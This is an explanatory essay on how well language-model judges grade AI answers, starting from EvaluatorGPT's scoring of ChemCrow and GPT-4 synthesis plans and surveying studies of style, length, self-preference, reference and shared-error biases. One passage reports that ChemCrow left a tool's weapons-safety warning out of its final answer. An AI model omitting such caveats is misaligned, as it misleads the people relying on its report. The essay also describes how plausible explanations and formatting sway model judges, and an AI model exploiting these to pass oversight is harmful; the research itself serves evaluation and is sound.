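GPT-4 also planned a synthesis of Ricci's catalyst, a related thiourea with the same fluorinated ring but an alcohol on its other half. It proposed protecting the alcohol with TBS, making the fluorinated isothiocyanate, joining it to the amine and removing the TBS. That route would probably work, because the last step restores an alcohol that belongs in the target. The Takemoto plan has much the same outline even though its target has no alcohol, so GPT-4 may have reused a familiar pattern where it did not fit.

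The judge gave ChemCrow a 7 and GPT-4 a 9 on both tasks, and both times praised GPT-4 for its protecting groups and stereochemistry. GPT-4's two answers share a type of target, a layout and several reagents, but only one of the routes can work. Two tasks are too few to generalize from, but the judge's grades did not reflect that difference here. On Ricci's catalyst, the judge also marked ChemCrow down for ignoring the need for protecting groups, although the robot made that catalyst in one step with the alcohol unprotected, and the mass signal matched.

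The judge's criticism of ChemCrow's Takemoto plan was partly fair. It was that the plan did not address the stereochemistry of the starting material, which the word "trans" does not fully specify, and gave no information on purification. Two of ChemCrow's seven instructions are to concentrate the mixture and purify the product, though they name no method. The judge also noted that GPT-4's answer does not mention purification at all, but still gave it a 9.

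The judge also credited ChemCrow with safety awareness for stating that the molecule is not a known chemical weapon or precursor. The tool had found only that the molecule was absent from one list, and its output included a warning that the molecule might still be usable as a weapon and that other tools should confirm the result. ChemCrow left out the warning, and the judge could not have detected the omission from the final answer.

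### Faults in the text and faults in the drawings

The published code confirms that EvaluatorGPT never received the drawings that the chemists had. For the Takemoto task, the code sends the judge the task, ChemCrow's answer and GPT-4's answer, in that order, with no images. The notebooks for Ricci's catalyst and the catalyst comparison do the same, so ChemCrow's answer still came first in these later runs.

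The drawings helped GPT-4 in one respect. For step 1, GPT-4 described a silyl ether but gave the name of a different compound. The researchers had to choose between the two and drew the silyl ether, with its cyclohexane intact, because it made more sense. A chemist who looked only at the published figure would not have seen the contradiction.

Most of the faults do not require a drawing at all:

| Fault in GPT-4's answer | In the expert analysis? | How a reader can find it |
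|---|---|---|
| The alcohol never becomes a nitrogen | Only in the general verdict that the route fails | Compare the names of the starting material and the target |
| The ring name does not match the silyl ether | Yes, in general terms | Draw the compound that the name describes |
| A dimethylamino group becomes an isothiocyanate | Not specifically | Know that the usual reaction needs an NH₂ group |
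| An aniline is made from itself | No | Know that the two names are synonyms |
| A thiourea forms without enough nitrogen | Not specifically | Count the nitrogens |
| The coupled product has two carbon–sulfur double bonds | Perhaps, under needless condensations | Draw the product |
| The protecting groups serve no purpose | Yes | Ask what each one protects |

Only the wrong ring name and the extra carbon–sulfur double bond are hard to spot without a drawing, and a careful reader could find even these by working through the names. The judge had the target's IUPAC name from the task and its SMILES string from ChemCrow's answer. So the lack of images cannot explain the 9. A text-only judge could have rejected the route just by noticing that the last step frees an alcohol and that the target's name contains none.

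Bran and colleagues read this example as evidence of style bias, but missing knowledge or instructions that discouraged checking could also explain the judge's comment. Missing knowledge seems a weak explanation for the aniline mistake because the synonym is elementary, but nobody tested GPT-4 on it separately.

### Correct tool output, wrongly read

ChemCrow made a different kind of mistake in two of the five repeat runs of the catalyst comparison task. It misread a correct result from its tools, which had returned `C=Cc1ccc(Cl)cc1` for Lindlar's catalyst and `CCc1ccc(Cl)cc1` for plain palladium. The only difference is the `=` in the first string, which marks a double bond in the side chain and makes the compound an alkene. The side chain in the second compound has only single bonds, as in an alkane.

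The summaries in the October 2023 preprint by Bran and colleagues show that in runs 3 and 4, ChemCrow called the second product a "trans-alkene" and attributed the difference between the products to the "stereochemistry of the double bond". It explained the difference correctly in the other three runs. Textbooks often contrast Lindlar's catalyst, which gives cis-alkenes, with a different method that gives trans-alkenes, and the model may have repeated that contrast by mistake. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens. With two errors in five, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

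Such a mistake is hard for a grader to catch. A grader that compares only the strings with a reference answer will pass runs 3 and 4, and one that reads only the explanation will find a fluent account of a real distinction in chemistry. To catch the mistake, the grader has to check whether the explanation describes the string. Bran and colleagues suggest giving the agent a model trained to describe molecular structures in words, which might prevent the misreading.

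The paper does not report EvaluatorGPT's grades for the five repeat runs. The notebook for this task contains another run, in which ChemCrow correctly described the second product as an alkane. The judge gave it a 9, deducting the last point for "minor inaccuracies in the SMILES representation of the products", although both strings were correct. GPT-4 also identified both products this time and got a 10 with no criticism, but its name for the first one, "1-chloro-4-(cis-ethenyl)benzene", includes a "cis" that has no meaning here.

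The chemists were almost as generous on this task. In the October preprint, their average grades are 9.5 for ChemCrow and 9.9 for GPT-4, although every published ChemCrow run contains the same "cis" mistake. They may have considered it trivial because it does not change which product forms. A judge that finds errors in correct strings is unlikely to notice a mistake that does change the product, such as calling an alkane a trans-alkene.

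## Experiments on what sways a model judge

EvaluatorGPT's comments on the Takemoto plans suggest that wording influenced its grades, but they cannot prove it. Better evidence comes from changing one feature of an answer and having the model grade it again.

Most such experiments change an answer's style but keep its content, so a good judge should give it the same score. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a language model padded answers with transitional phrases, added scholarly terms or inserted a plausible citation. Other experiments keep the style and plant an error, which should lower the score. *YESciEval* (2025) does this with answers to science questions, using a subtle and an extreme kind of error for each of nine rubric criteria.

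None of these experiments used synthesis plans, so applying them to ChemCrow takes some guesswork.

### A wrong fact against a change of tone

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, used both designs on the same answers. They took a small Llama 3 model's replies to the 500 questions of Arena-Hard-Auto, a test that scores a model by how often a judge prefers its answers to GPT-4's. They changed one important fact in each reply by hand. For the style changes, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the replies without altering or removing any factual claim. GPT-4o-mini also served as the judge.

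| Change made to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

If the original answers had won half of their comparisons, a 13% fall would reduce that share to 43.5%, and a 63% fall would reduce it to 18.5%.

The small penalty for a wrong fact could mean that the judge missed the error or that it detected the error but gave it little weight. A small deduction may be fair in a long general answer with many correct statements, but one wrong reagent can ruin a synthesis plan. A judge that applied the same weighting to chemistry would grade a failed synthesis as a good answer with a small flaw.

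Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for separate scores on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. The style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. Style may have decided the grade, but the judges may equally have formed one overall impression and based the style score on it, so the altered answers are better evidence of how style affects the grade.

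### Length

Compressing an answer can remove useful explanation even if every fact survives, so the 63% fall is not due to length alone. The same problem affects the best-known measurement of length bias. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) studied a test in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline model won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, but 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

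Their correction estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. It first fits a model of the judge's past verdicts:

log-odds of a win = (difference between the models) + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (effect of the request's difficulty)

φ measures how strongly length affects the judge for a given model. The tanh function flattens out, so the first hundred extra words affect the judge more than the next hundred. Setting the length difference to zero removes the middle term, and the remaining terms give the corrected win rate. The correction narrowed the baseline model's range of win rates between concise and detailed answers from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on public votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

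This correction would have been little use to the ChemCrow team because estimating its terms requires hundreds of comparisons, and they had about a dozen. It also brings the judge into closer agreement with public voters, who may themselves respond to surface features, as Dubois and colleagues admit.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated length from content more cleanly. He compared 50 answers with expanded versions that added words but no new facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. He also used 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other cut to about 40% of its length. The five judges picked the complete answer in 88–100% of those pairs, but they disagreed about padding:

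| Judge | Preference for padded text | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Each figure is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the padded or formatted version minus the share in which it chose the other version, so 0 means no preference. The length figures need confirmation because Soumik worked alone and corrected his method during revision, and one passage still contains the claim that every judge preferred the shorter text.

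The evidence closest to chemistry comes from answers about polymer design. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between an answer's length and its grade was at most 0.15, and GPT-5's answers did not score higher despite being two to four times as long as those of specially trained models. But the study did not vary length while holding content fixed, so faults in the longer answers could have offset a bias toward length.

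EvaluatorGPT may have had a length bias, since it was an older model related to Dubois's judge. But if such a bias can change sign between models, nobody can infer the size of EvaluatorGPT's bias from later judges.

### Layout, confidence and citations

The last column of the table shows how strongly the model judges preferred markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) to plain prose with the same content. Soumik averaged the results over both orders of the answers, so position cannot explain the preference. He also had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. The gap is wide, though two people are too few to set a human standard.

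Layout probably explains little of the Takemoto result, because both answers set out a series of steps. Confidence is a more likely explanation. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judges on answers with phrases that express certainty or doubt. All of the judges, including GPT-4o, marked down answers with either kind of phrase, and they marked down doubt more heavily.

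ChemCrow and GPT-4 both lost marks in April for admitting what they could not check. A bias towards GPT-4's writing would not explain GPT-4's loss. But each admission also left part of the task undone, so testing whether the wording mattered would require grading the same answer with the admission deleted.

Citations are another cue that a judge can reward without checking. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) calls this authority bias and lists it alongside biases towards longer answers and majority opinion. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases and also reported each judge's accuracy on the unaltered answers, which helps to distinguish judges misled by a cue from those that would have been wrong anyway. Even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of the biases.

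### Plausible explanations

In practice, answers usually come with explanations, and the explanation for a wrong answer can sound convincing. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges that can read images, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts and misleading pictures, with 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The judges received each answer alone and then with an explanation that supported it.

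Even without explanations, the judges passed an average of 58% of wrong answers. Adding a plain justification raised that rate to 70%, and adding a worked chain of reasoning raised it to 71%. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect", 36–39% passed once a plausible explanation was added.

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept right answers as well. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers used signal detection theory, which describes a judge by two numbers:

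- d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)
- c = ½ [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means that the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means that it accepts answers more readily. Without explanations, the judges rejected on average 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.54 and a c of about −0.46. With plain justifications, the shares fell to 29.7% and 12.6%, which gives a d′ of about 0.61 and a c of about −0.84. The judges became much more lenient but hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

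Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques, and the more rhetorical ones misled the judges no more than the others, so eloquence did not seem to matter. Empty explanations made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from other questions made them much stricter. So the judges were responding to whether the text supported the answer. Bran and colleagues blamed fluency for EvaluatorGPT's high grades, but on this evidence coherent support for a wrong conclusion may matter more.

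Leniency alone could explain why the phenol route to acetaminophen got a 9, but not why it scored higher than ChemCrow's correct route, because a more lenient judge would raise both grades. The order could reverse only if GPT-4's answers contained more supporting text. That may have happened with Takemoto's catalyst, where GPT-4 presented a strategy with protecting groups while ChemCrow gave only a laboratory procedure.

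Newer judges are not always better. Explanations lowered the share of wrong answers that GPT-5.4 rejected from 35% to 27%. They did not lower the share for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rejected 62% without them. For GPT-5.6 Luna, explanations lowered the share on a second set of images but not on the main questions.

### Self-preference and its proposed mechanisms

GPT-4 wrote the plain answers that EvaluatorGPT favoured. Researchers have proposed that a judge might favour its own text because it recognises the text as its own or because the text is familiar to it.

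In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) used summaries of 2,000 news articles to ask GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one they had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and judges that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more.

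Something else that the training changed could have caused this link. To check this, the researchers trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or readability, and these fit the same trend. When the researchers attached false authorship labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own on one of the two sets of articles, but the labels made no clear difference on the other. Panickssery and colleagues accept that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

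In the same experiment, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries. They averaged over both orders, but EvaluatorGPT always read ChemCrow's answer first.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue for familiarity. They measure it by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

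perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each word, given the words before it)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and it would be 4 if the model had given every word a probability of one in four. Models usually assign low perplexity to their own writing. Most of the open models that Wataoka and colleagues tested as judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and it made little difference whether the judge had written them. If this explanation is right, self-preference is a side effect of a general tendency to favour predictable text.

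A preference for familiar text fits the ChemCrow case better than a judge's recognition of its own writing does, because GPT-4 had written up both answers but only ChemCrow's contained text copied from tools. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain GPT-4's perplexity, so their results do not show whether GPT-4 also favors familiar text.

Later work suggests that familiarity is only part of the mechanism. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at the most predictable quarter of outputs, where familiarity should give a judge's own work little advantage. The self-preference ratio there, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions.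 Self-preference was also stronger for outputs the judge recognised as its own.

### When the judge's own answer is better

A judge that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. To account for this, Wataoka and colleagues compared judges' choices with human votes on real chatbot conversations. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested.

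That number probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, or 88%. The pairs in which they preferred the weaker model's answer were probably closer, and judges make more mistakes on close pairs even when neither answer is their own.

Other researchers compare a judge with outside graders. *Play Favorites* (2025) used human scores to adjust for quality and still found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Controlling for length hardly changed the estimates. Llama 3 8B, however, tended to underrate the faithfulness of its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did.

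These comparisons hold quality fixed but do not separate self-preference from missing knowledge. A judge that misses a mistake in its own answer might give the same high grade to another model's answer containing that mistake.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for measuring self-preference. They took questions on which the judge's own answer had lost to a reference answer, and replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to that reference. They counted as self-preference only the votes the judge gave its own answer beyond those it gave the replacement.

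On a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 62% and other models' wrong answers about 43%, so self-preference accounted for only 19 points. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 35.5% on the same test, just 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment, the effect reversed for GPT-4, which favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own by about 18 points on one set of articles and 23 on the other. These results remove much of the reason to assume that GPT-4 favoured its own summaries. They don't establish the opposite bias, because they rest on only 59 and 104 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which were inferior.

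For ChemCrow, this makes self-preference a weaker explanation than it seemed in 2024. A direct test would replace GPT-4's impossible phenol route with an equally impossible one written by another developer's model. If EvaluatorGPT still gave it a 9, the original score would have had little to do with which model wrote the route.

### Prompts and corrections

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to watch for bias. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested system prompts that do this. The prompts reduced biases such as deference to authority or to majority opinion by at most 19% on questions of preference and 14% on questions of fact, so most of the bias remained.

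The same study found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before answering, resisted bias better than ordinary models on factual questions. But they tended to prefer whichever answer came later, and phrases that imitate reasoning, such as "wait, let me think", affected their verdicts. GPT-4's "after checking" in the nerve-agent task is a similar cue. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion, that reasoning first makes a judge less sensitive to the length and order of the answers.

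Asking an ordinary judge to reason step by step also helped in Soumik's tests, lowering the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. When he combined reasoning with a rubric and a swap of the answer order, Claude's agreement with human voters rose from 58% to 69.5%, but its preference for markdown was 0.73, slightly above the original 0.68. A judge can therefore agree with humans more often and still reward layout. Soumik recommends giving both answers the same layout before grading, which removes the cue.

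Self-preference is harder to remove. Step-by-step reasoning gave inconsistent results in Roytburg's controlled tests, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more when they used it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dropping the rubric did not weaken the bias. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

Cai and colleagues tried two defences against plausible explanations, warning the judge and making it solve the problem before grading. Neither worked reliably across models. They also tested 70 easy questions, which nearly all of their screening models had answered correctly. Persuasive explanations led judges to accept wrong answers even to questions they could answer correctly on their own.

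## Whether a model can grade what it cannot solve

Bran and colleagues explained EvaluatorGPT's grades mainly by arguing that a model that cannot answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade the answers. It is equally plausible that such a model could grade them, because checking a solution often takes less skill than finding one. For example, a computer can be unable to find the two prime factors of a very large number, yet quickly check a proposed pair by multiplying them. If chemistry worked the same way, GPT-4 could grade chemistry answers well even if it were poor at solving the problems itself.

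### Checking and producing in chemistry

Some chemistry does work this way. Planning a route to acetaminophen takes training, but noticing that GPT-4's phenol route has no source of nitrogen takes only counting. Other claims are as hard to check as they are to make:

| Claim in the answer | What a check requires | Easier than producing the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The equation balances | Counting atoms | Yes |
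| The name and the SMILES string describe the same molecule | Naming software | Yes |
| The last step gives the requested compound | Following each group through the route | Usually |
| The reaction works as written | Predicting the outcome or running the reaction | Mostly not |
| The proposed molecule is non-toxic | Test results for that molecule | No |

Easy checks, such as whether an equation balances, can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. The equation for the ether-forming reaction in the ChemCrow tasks balances, yet the reaction can fail when a base is present. A grader can foresee this only by predicting how the reagents will react with each other, which is the problem the writer of the plan had to solve.

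Grading can be harder than planning, because a planner can choose a familiar route while a grader has to assess whatever route it receives. The grader needs six correct predictions to approve a six-step plan, but only one to reject it.

### Questions the judge solves and questions it fails

The most direct test of Bran and colleagues' explanation comes from finance and maths. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial professionals write 160 questions with full reference answers, which took about an hour per question. They added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer, failing it if any part was wrong. Five of the six models then graded the answers. Because these judges had also answered the questions themselves, the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right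 from those it got wrong.

For GPT-4o, agreement with the human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was as follows:

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Comparing two answers, question solved | Comparing two answers, question failed | Grading one answer, question solved | Grading one answer, question failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
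| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Each comparison paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Ignoring ties, a kappa of 0.78 means the judge picked the correct answer about 89% of the time, and a kappa of 0.30 means it did so about 65% of the time.

On the questions GPT-4o failed, its kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when the prompt included an expert's answer. So GPT-4o could read and compare the answers well enough but had lacked the solution, and its low kappa wasn't simply due to those questions being harder for anyone to grade. This is good evidence for Bran and colleagues' explanation, though they put it too strongly for GPT-4o, since 65% is still better than guessing. Phi 4, a smaller model, fits their description exactly. Its kappa on failed questions was −0.08 without an expert's answer and 0.75 with one.

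The improvement may be overstated because the human markers also saw the expert answers. A judge given the same answers would tend to agree with the markers even where an expert had made a mistake.

On questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, it graded worse with its own answer as a reference than with no reference, as one would expect if it treated its wrong answer as correct. This limits the usefulness of having a judge first solve the problem in a separate prompt, a method that had helped GPT-4 grade answers to ten elementary maths questions.

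*JudgeBench* links grading to solving by testing judges on hard questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. Pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one gave 350 pairs, 154 of them from college-level exam questions in subjects that include chemistry. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so writing style offers little clue to which is correct. The paper reports that GPT-4o and many other strong judges did only slightly better than random guessing. This comparison may understate their performance, because each judge saw every pair in both orders and contradictory choices counted as errors. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score about 25%, not 50%.

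Newer judges score much higher on JudgeBench. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports scores between 67% and 94% for seven recent models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, although it may not have scored them in the same way as the older judges. Newer models also solve more hard questions, so the improvement fits the idea that a model's ability to grade answers depends on its ability to solve the questions.

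### When the reference is wrong or too narrow

A reference helps only if it is right. When Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, they found that 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. They also tested the damage deliberately, by editing expert answers so that they kept their style but reached the wrong result. On questions that GPT-4o could solve, average agreement between the five judges and the human markers was:

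- 0.69 with the expert's answer
- 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had confirmed as correct
- 0.46 with no reference
- 0.50 with the answer to an unrelated question
- 0.21 with the subtly wrong answer

The judges ignored an irrelevant reference but followed a plausible wrong one, so they marked correct answers as wrong. In a few cases, a judge detected the error and rejected the reference. The small gap between the expert's answer and the confirmed GPT-4o answer also suggests that an expert can check a reference instead of writing one, which could reduce costs.

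Some judges reject a reference because it conflicts with their own answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with false ones and told the judges to grade by the reference alone, so an answer that matched the false reference should have passed. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o followed this rule in 98.5% of cases with the original references but in only 49.8% with random answers of the same type in their place. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

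GPT-4o's tendency to override the reference would help if the answer key were wrong and hurt if GPT-4o were wrong. A judge that wrongly predicts a reaction will work might reject a correct reference that contradicts that prediction. Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that this is uncommon, since expert references corrected most of GPT-4o's bad verdicts, and many of the swapped answers in Lee's test were absurd. GPT-5, by contrast, follows the reference so closely that any error in the key will carry over into its grades.

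Such errors can be hard to find. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known test of research-level scientific programming. They report that detecting 78% of the defects that had lowered models' scores requires specialist knowledge of physics or maths.

Even a correct reference can mislead a judge if the question has many good answers, as most requests for a synthesis do. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found this with news summaries in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. When they showed a judge the original article, more of its complaints identified real errors. Adding a correct reference summary alongside the article erased 82% of that gain. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. The study comes from a company, and only 32 of its 81 tested predictions met the researchers' preset bar, so the exact numbers deserve less weight than the direction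 of the effects.

The same problem could arise with Takemoto's catalyst, where the reverse of ChemCrow's route is also sound. A judge given only ChemCrow's route as its reference might fail the reverse route for being different.

Kumar and colleagues found the source material more useful than the reference summary. They had three judges with very different prices check claims against documents. The judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on good items and on bad items) was 57–59% without the source and 78–80% with it. In a ChemCrow task, the closest thing to a source is the raw tool output. EvaluatorGPT graded the Takemoto plans without that output, so it had no access to the safety warning that ChemCrow had left out.

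### Finding errors in scientific work

A judge with no reference has to find errors unaided. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with SPOT, a set of 83 papers in ten fields containing 91 errors that their authors had publicly acknowledged. The models received each paper's full text and images and had to list every error and its location. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors on average. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one, so a reader would have to check about 16 reported errors to find one confirmed error.

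These numbers come from early 2025 models, and the task is harsher than grading a synthesis plan. The papers average about 13,000 tokens, and any error a model reports that isn't on the list of recorded errors counts as a false alarm. Son and colleagues think the models are very unlikely to have found real errors that nobody had recorded.

Results also varied widely by type of error. With four attempts, o3 found 63% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures, while GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44% of the duplicated figures. Only three of SPOT's 91 errors involve a wrong or mislabelled reagent, the type closest to ChemCrow's problem, and that is too few to measure how well models catch such mistakes.

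Researchers can build larger tests by planting errors. *FLAWS* (2025) inserted errors into machine-learning papers, and the best model identified 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages per paper.

For a more recent test, *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and removed the results. Reviewers had rated the methods of 641 as sound and 458 as unsound. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged whether each planned experiment could test its hypothesis, a simple verdict like the one a judge of synthesis plans would give.

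On average, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals. The reviewers had seen the full papers, so some flaws may have been visible only in the results. To check this, 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same text the models had. The models still approved an average of 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong:

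| | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Average, ordinary prompt | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Average, strict prompt | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 35.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, strict prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary prompt | 71.8% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 27.8% | 66.4% |

The strict prompt made the models reject more proposals, both good and bad, without making them better at telling the two apart. Their d′, calculated from the average rates, fell from about 0.75 to 0.49. GPT-5.4 was the best judge with the ordinary prompt, but it rejected every proposal with the strict one, which made it useless as a judge.

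This matters for the simplest remedy for ChemCrow's judge, a prompt that requires correct chemistry. For errors beyond EvaluatorGPT's knowledge, such a prompt would probably have lowered both systems' grades without changing their order. However, soundness in machine learning is a looser notion than whether a reaction works, and nobody has run the same test on synthesis plans.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

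A panel of judges from different developers might supply knowledge that a single judge lacks, but only if the judges make different mistakes.

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, wrote 1,125 questions based on real research tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. They compared GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two of these models was above 0.8.

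That correlation is between the models' accuracies on different types of task, such as predicting reactions or working out structures from spectra. Two models that both do well on easy types and badly on hard ones would have a high correlation even if they never gave the same wrong answer.

Better evidence, though from a small sample, comes from 22 chemistry questions about making metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals of metal atoms and organic linkers. Song and colleagues report that all four models made the same mistake on four of the questions. All four were right on 16 others and split on the remaining two, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*. A majority vote could therefore have corrected two answers at most.

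Much larger samples exist for general knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

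Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

Where ChemCrow's tools had corrected GPT-4, a GPT-4 judge that graded by its own answers could have ranked ChemCrow below plain GPT-4 even without any style bias. But EvaluatorGPT read both answers and could revise its own in response, so this can explain only part of its behaviour.

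Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel loses through shared errors. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and decided whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between them (φ) was 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member was 6.5 points more accurate than the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

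The correct label in these tests was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed, so some shared errors may be reasonable readings that the majority rejected. Chemistry has fewer such cases, and a panel of judges might do better or worse there. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them about as informative as 3.5 independent judges.

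Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 mistakes that a decision model made when grading health answers. Three language-model judges, which are a different type, repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if the errors were independent.

A panel can still help remove the biases of individual judges, such as a preference for markdown that GPT-4o does not share, but it does little to correct a factual error that every member makes. *JuryProbe* (2026) therefore treats agreement among judges working without references as a possible warning sign. It estimates when a panel's members are likely to miss the same false claim and sends risky approvals to be checked against evidence.

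### How far newer models change this

Language models solve many more science problems than they did in 2023, but the improvement is uneven. Song and colleagues did not test the original GPT-4, but its successor GPT-4o averaged 49% across the four sciences in their test and GPT-5 averaged 66%, according to The Decoder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest in chemistry, at 60%. GPT-5 scored 85% on questions about planning syntheses but 23% on working out structures from NMR spectra, which record how atoms in a molecule respond to a magnetic field.

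Those models date from 2025, and later ones probably solve more. Faulty tests can also hide progress. The strongest models of 2026 seemed stuck at about 60% on SciCode until Hu and colleagues found that faults in the test were lowering their scores.

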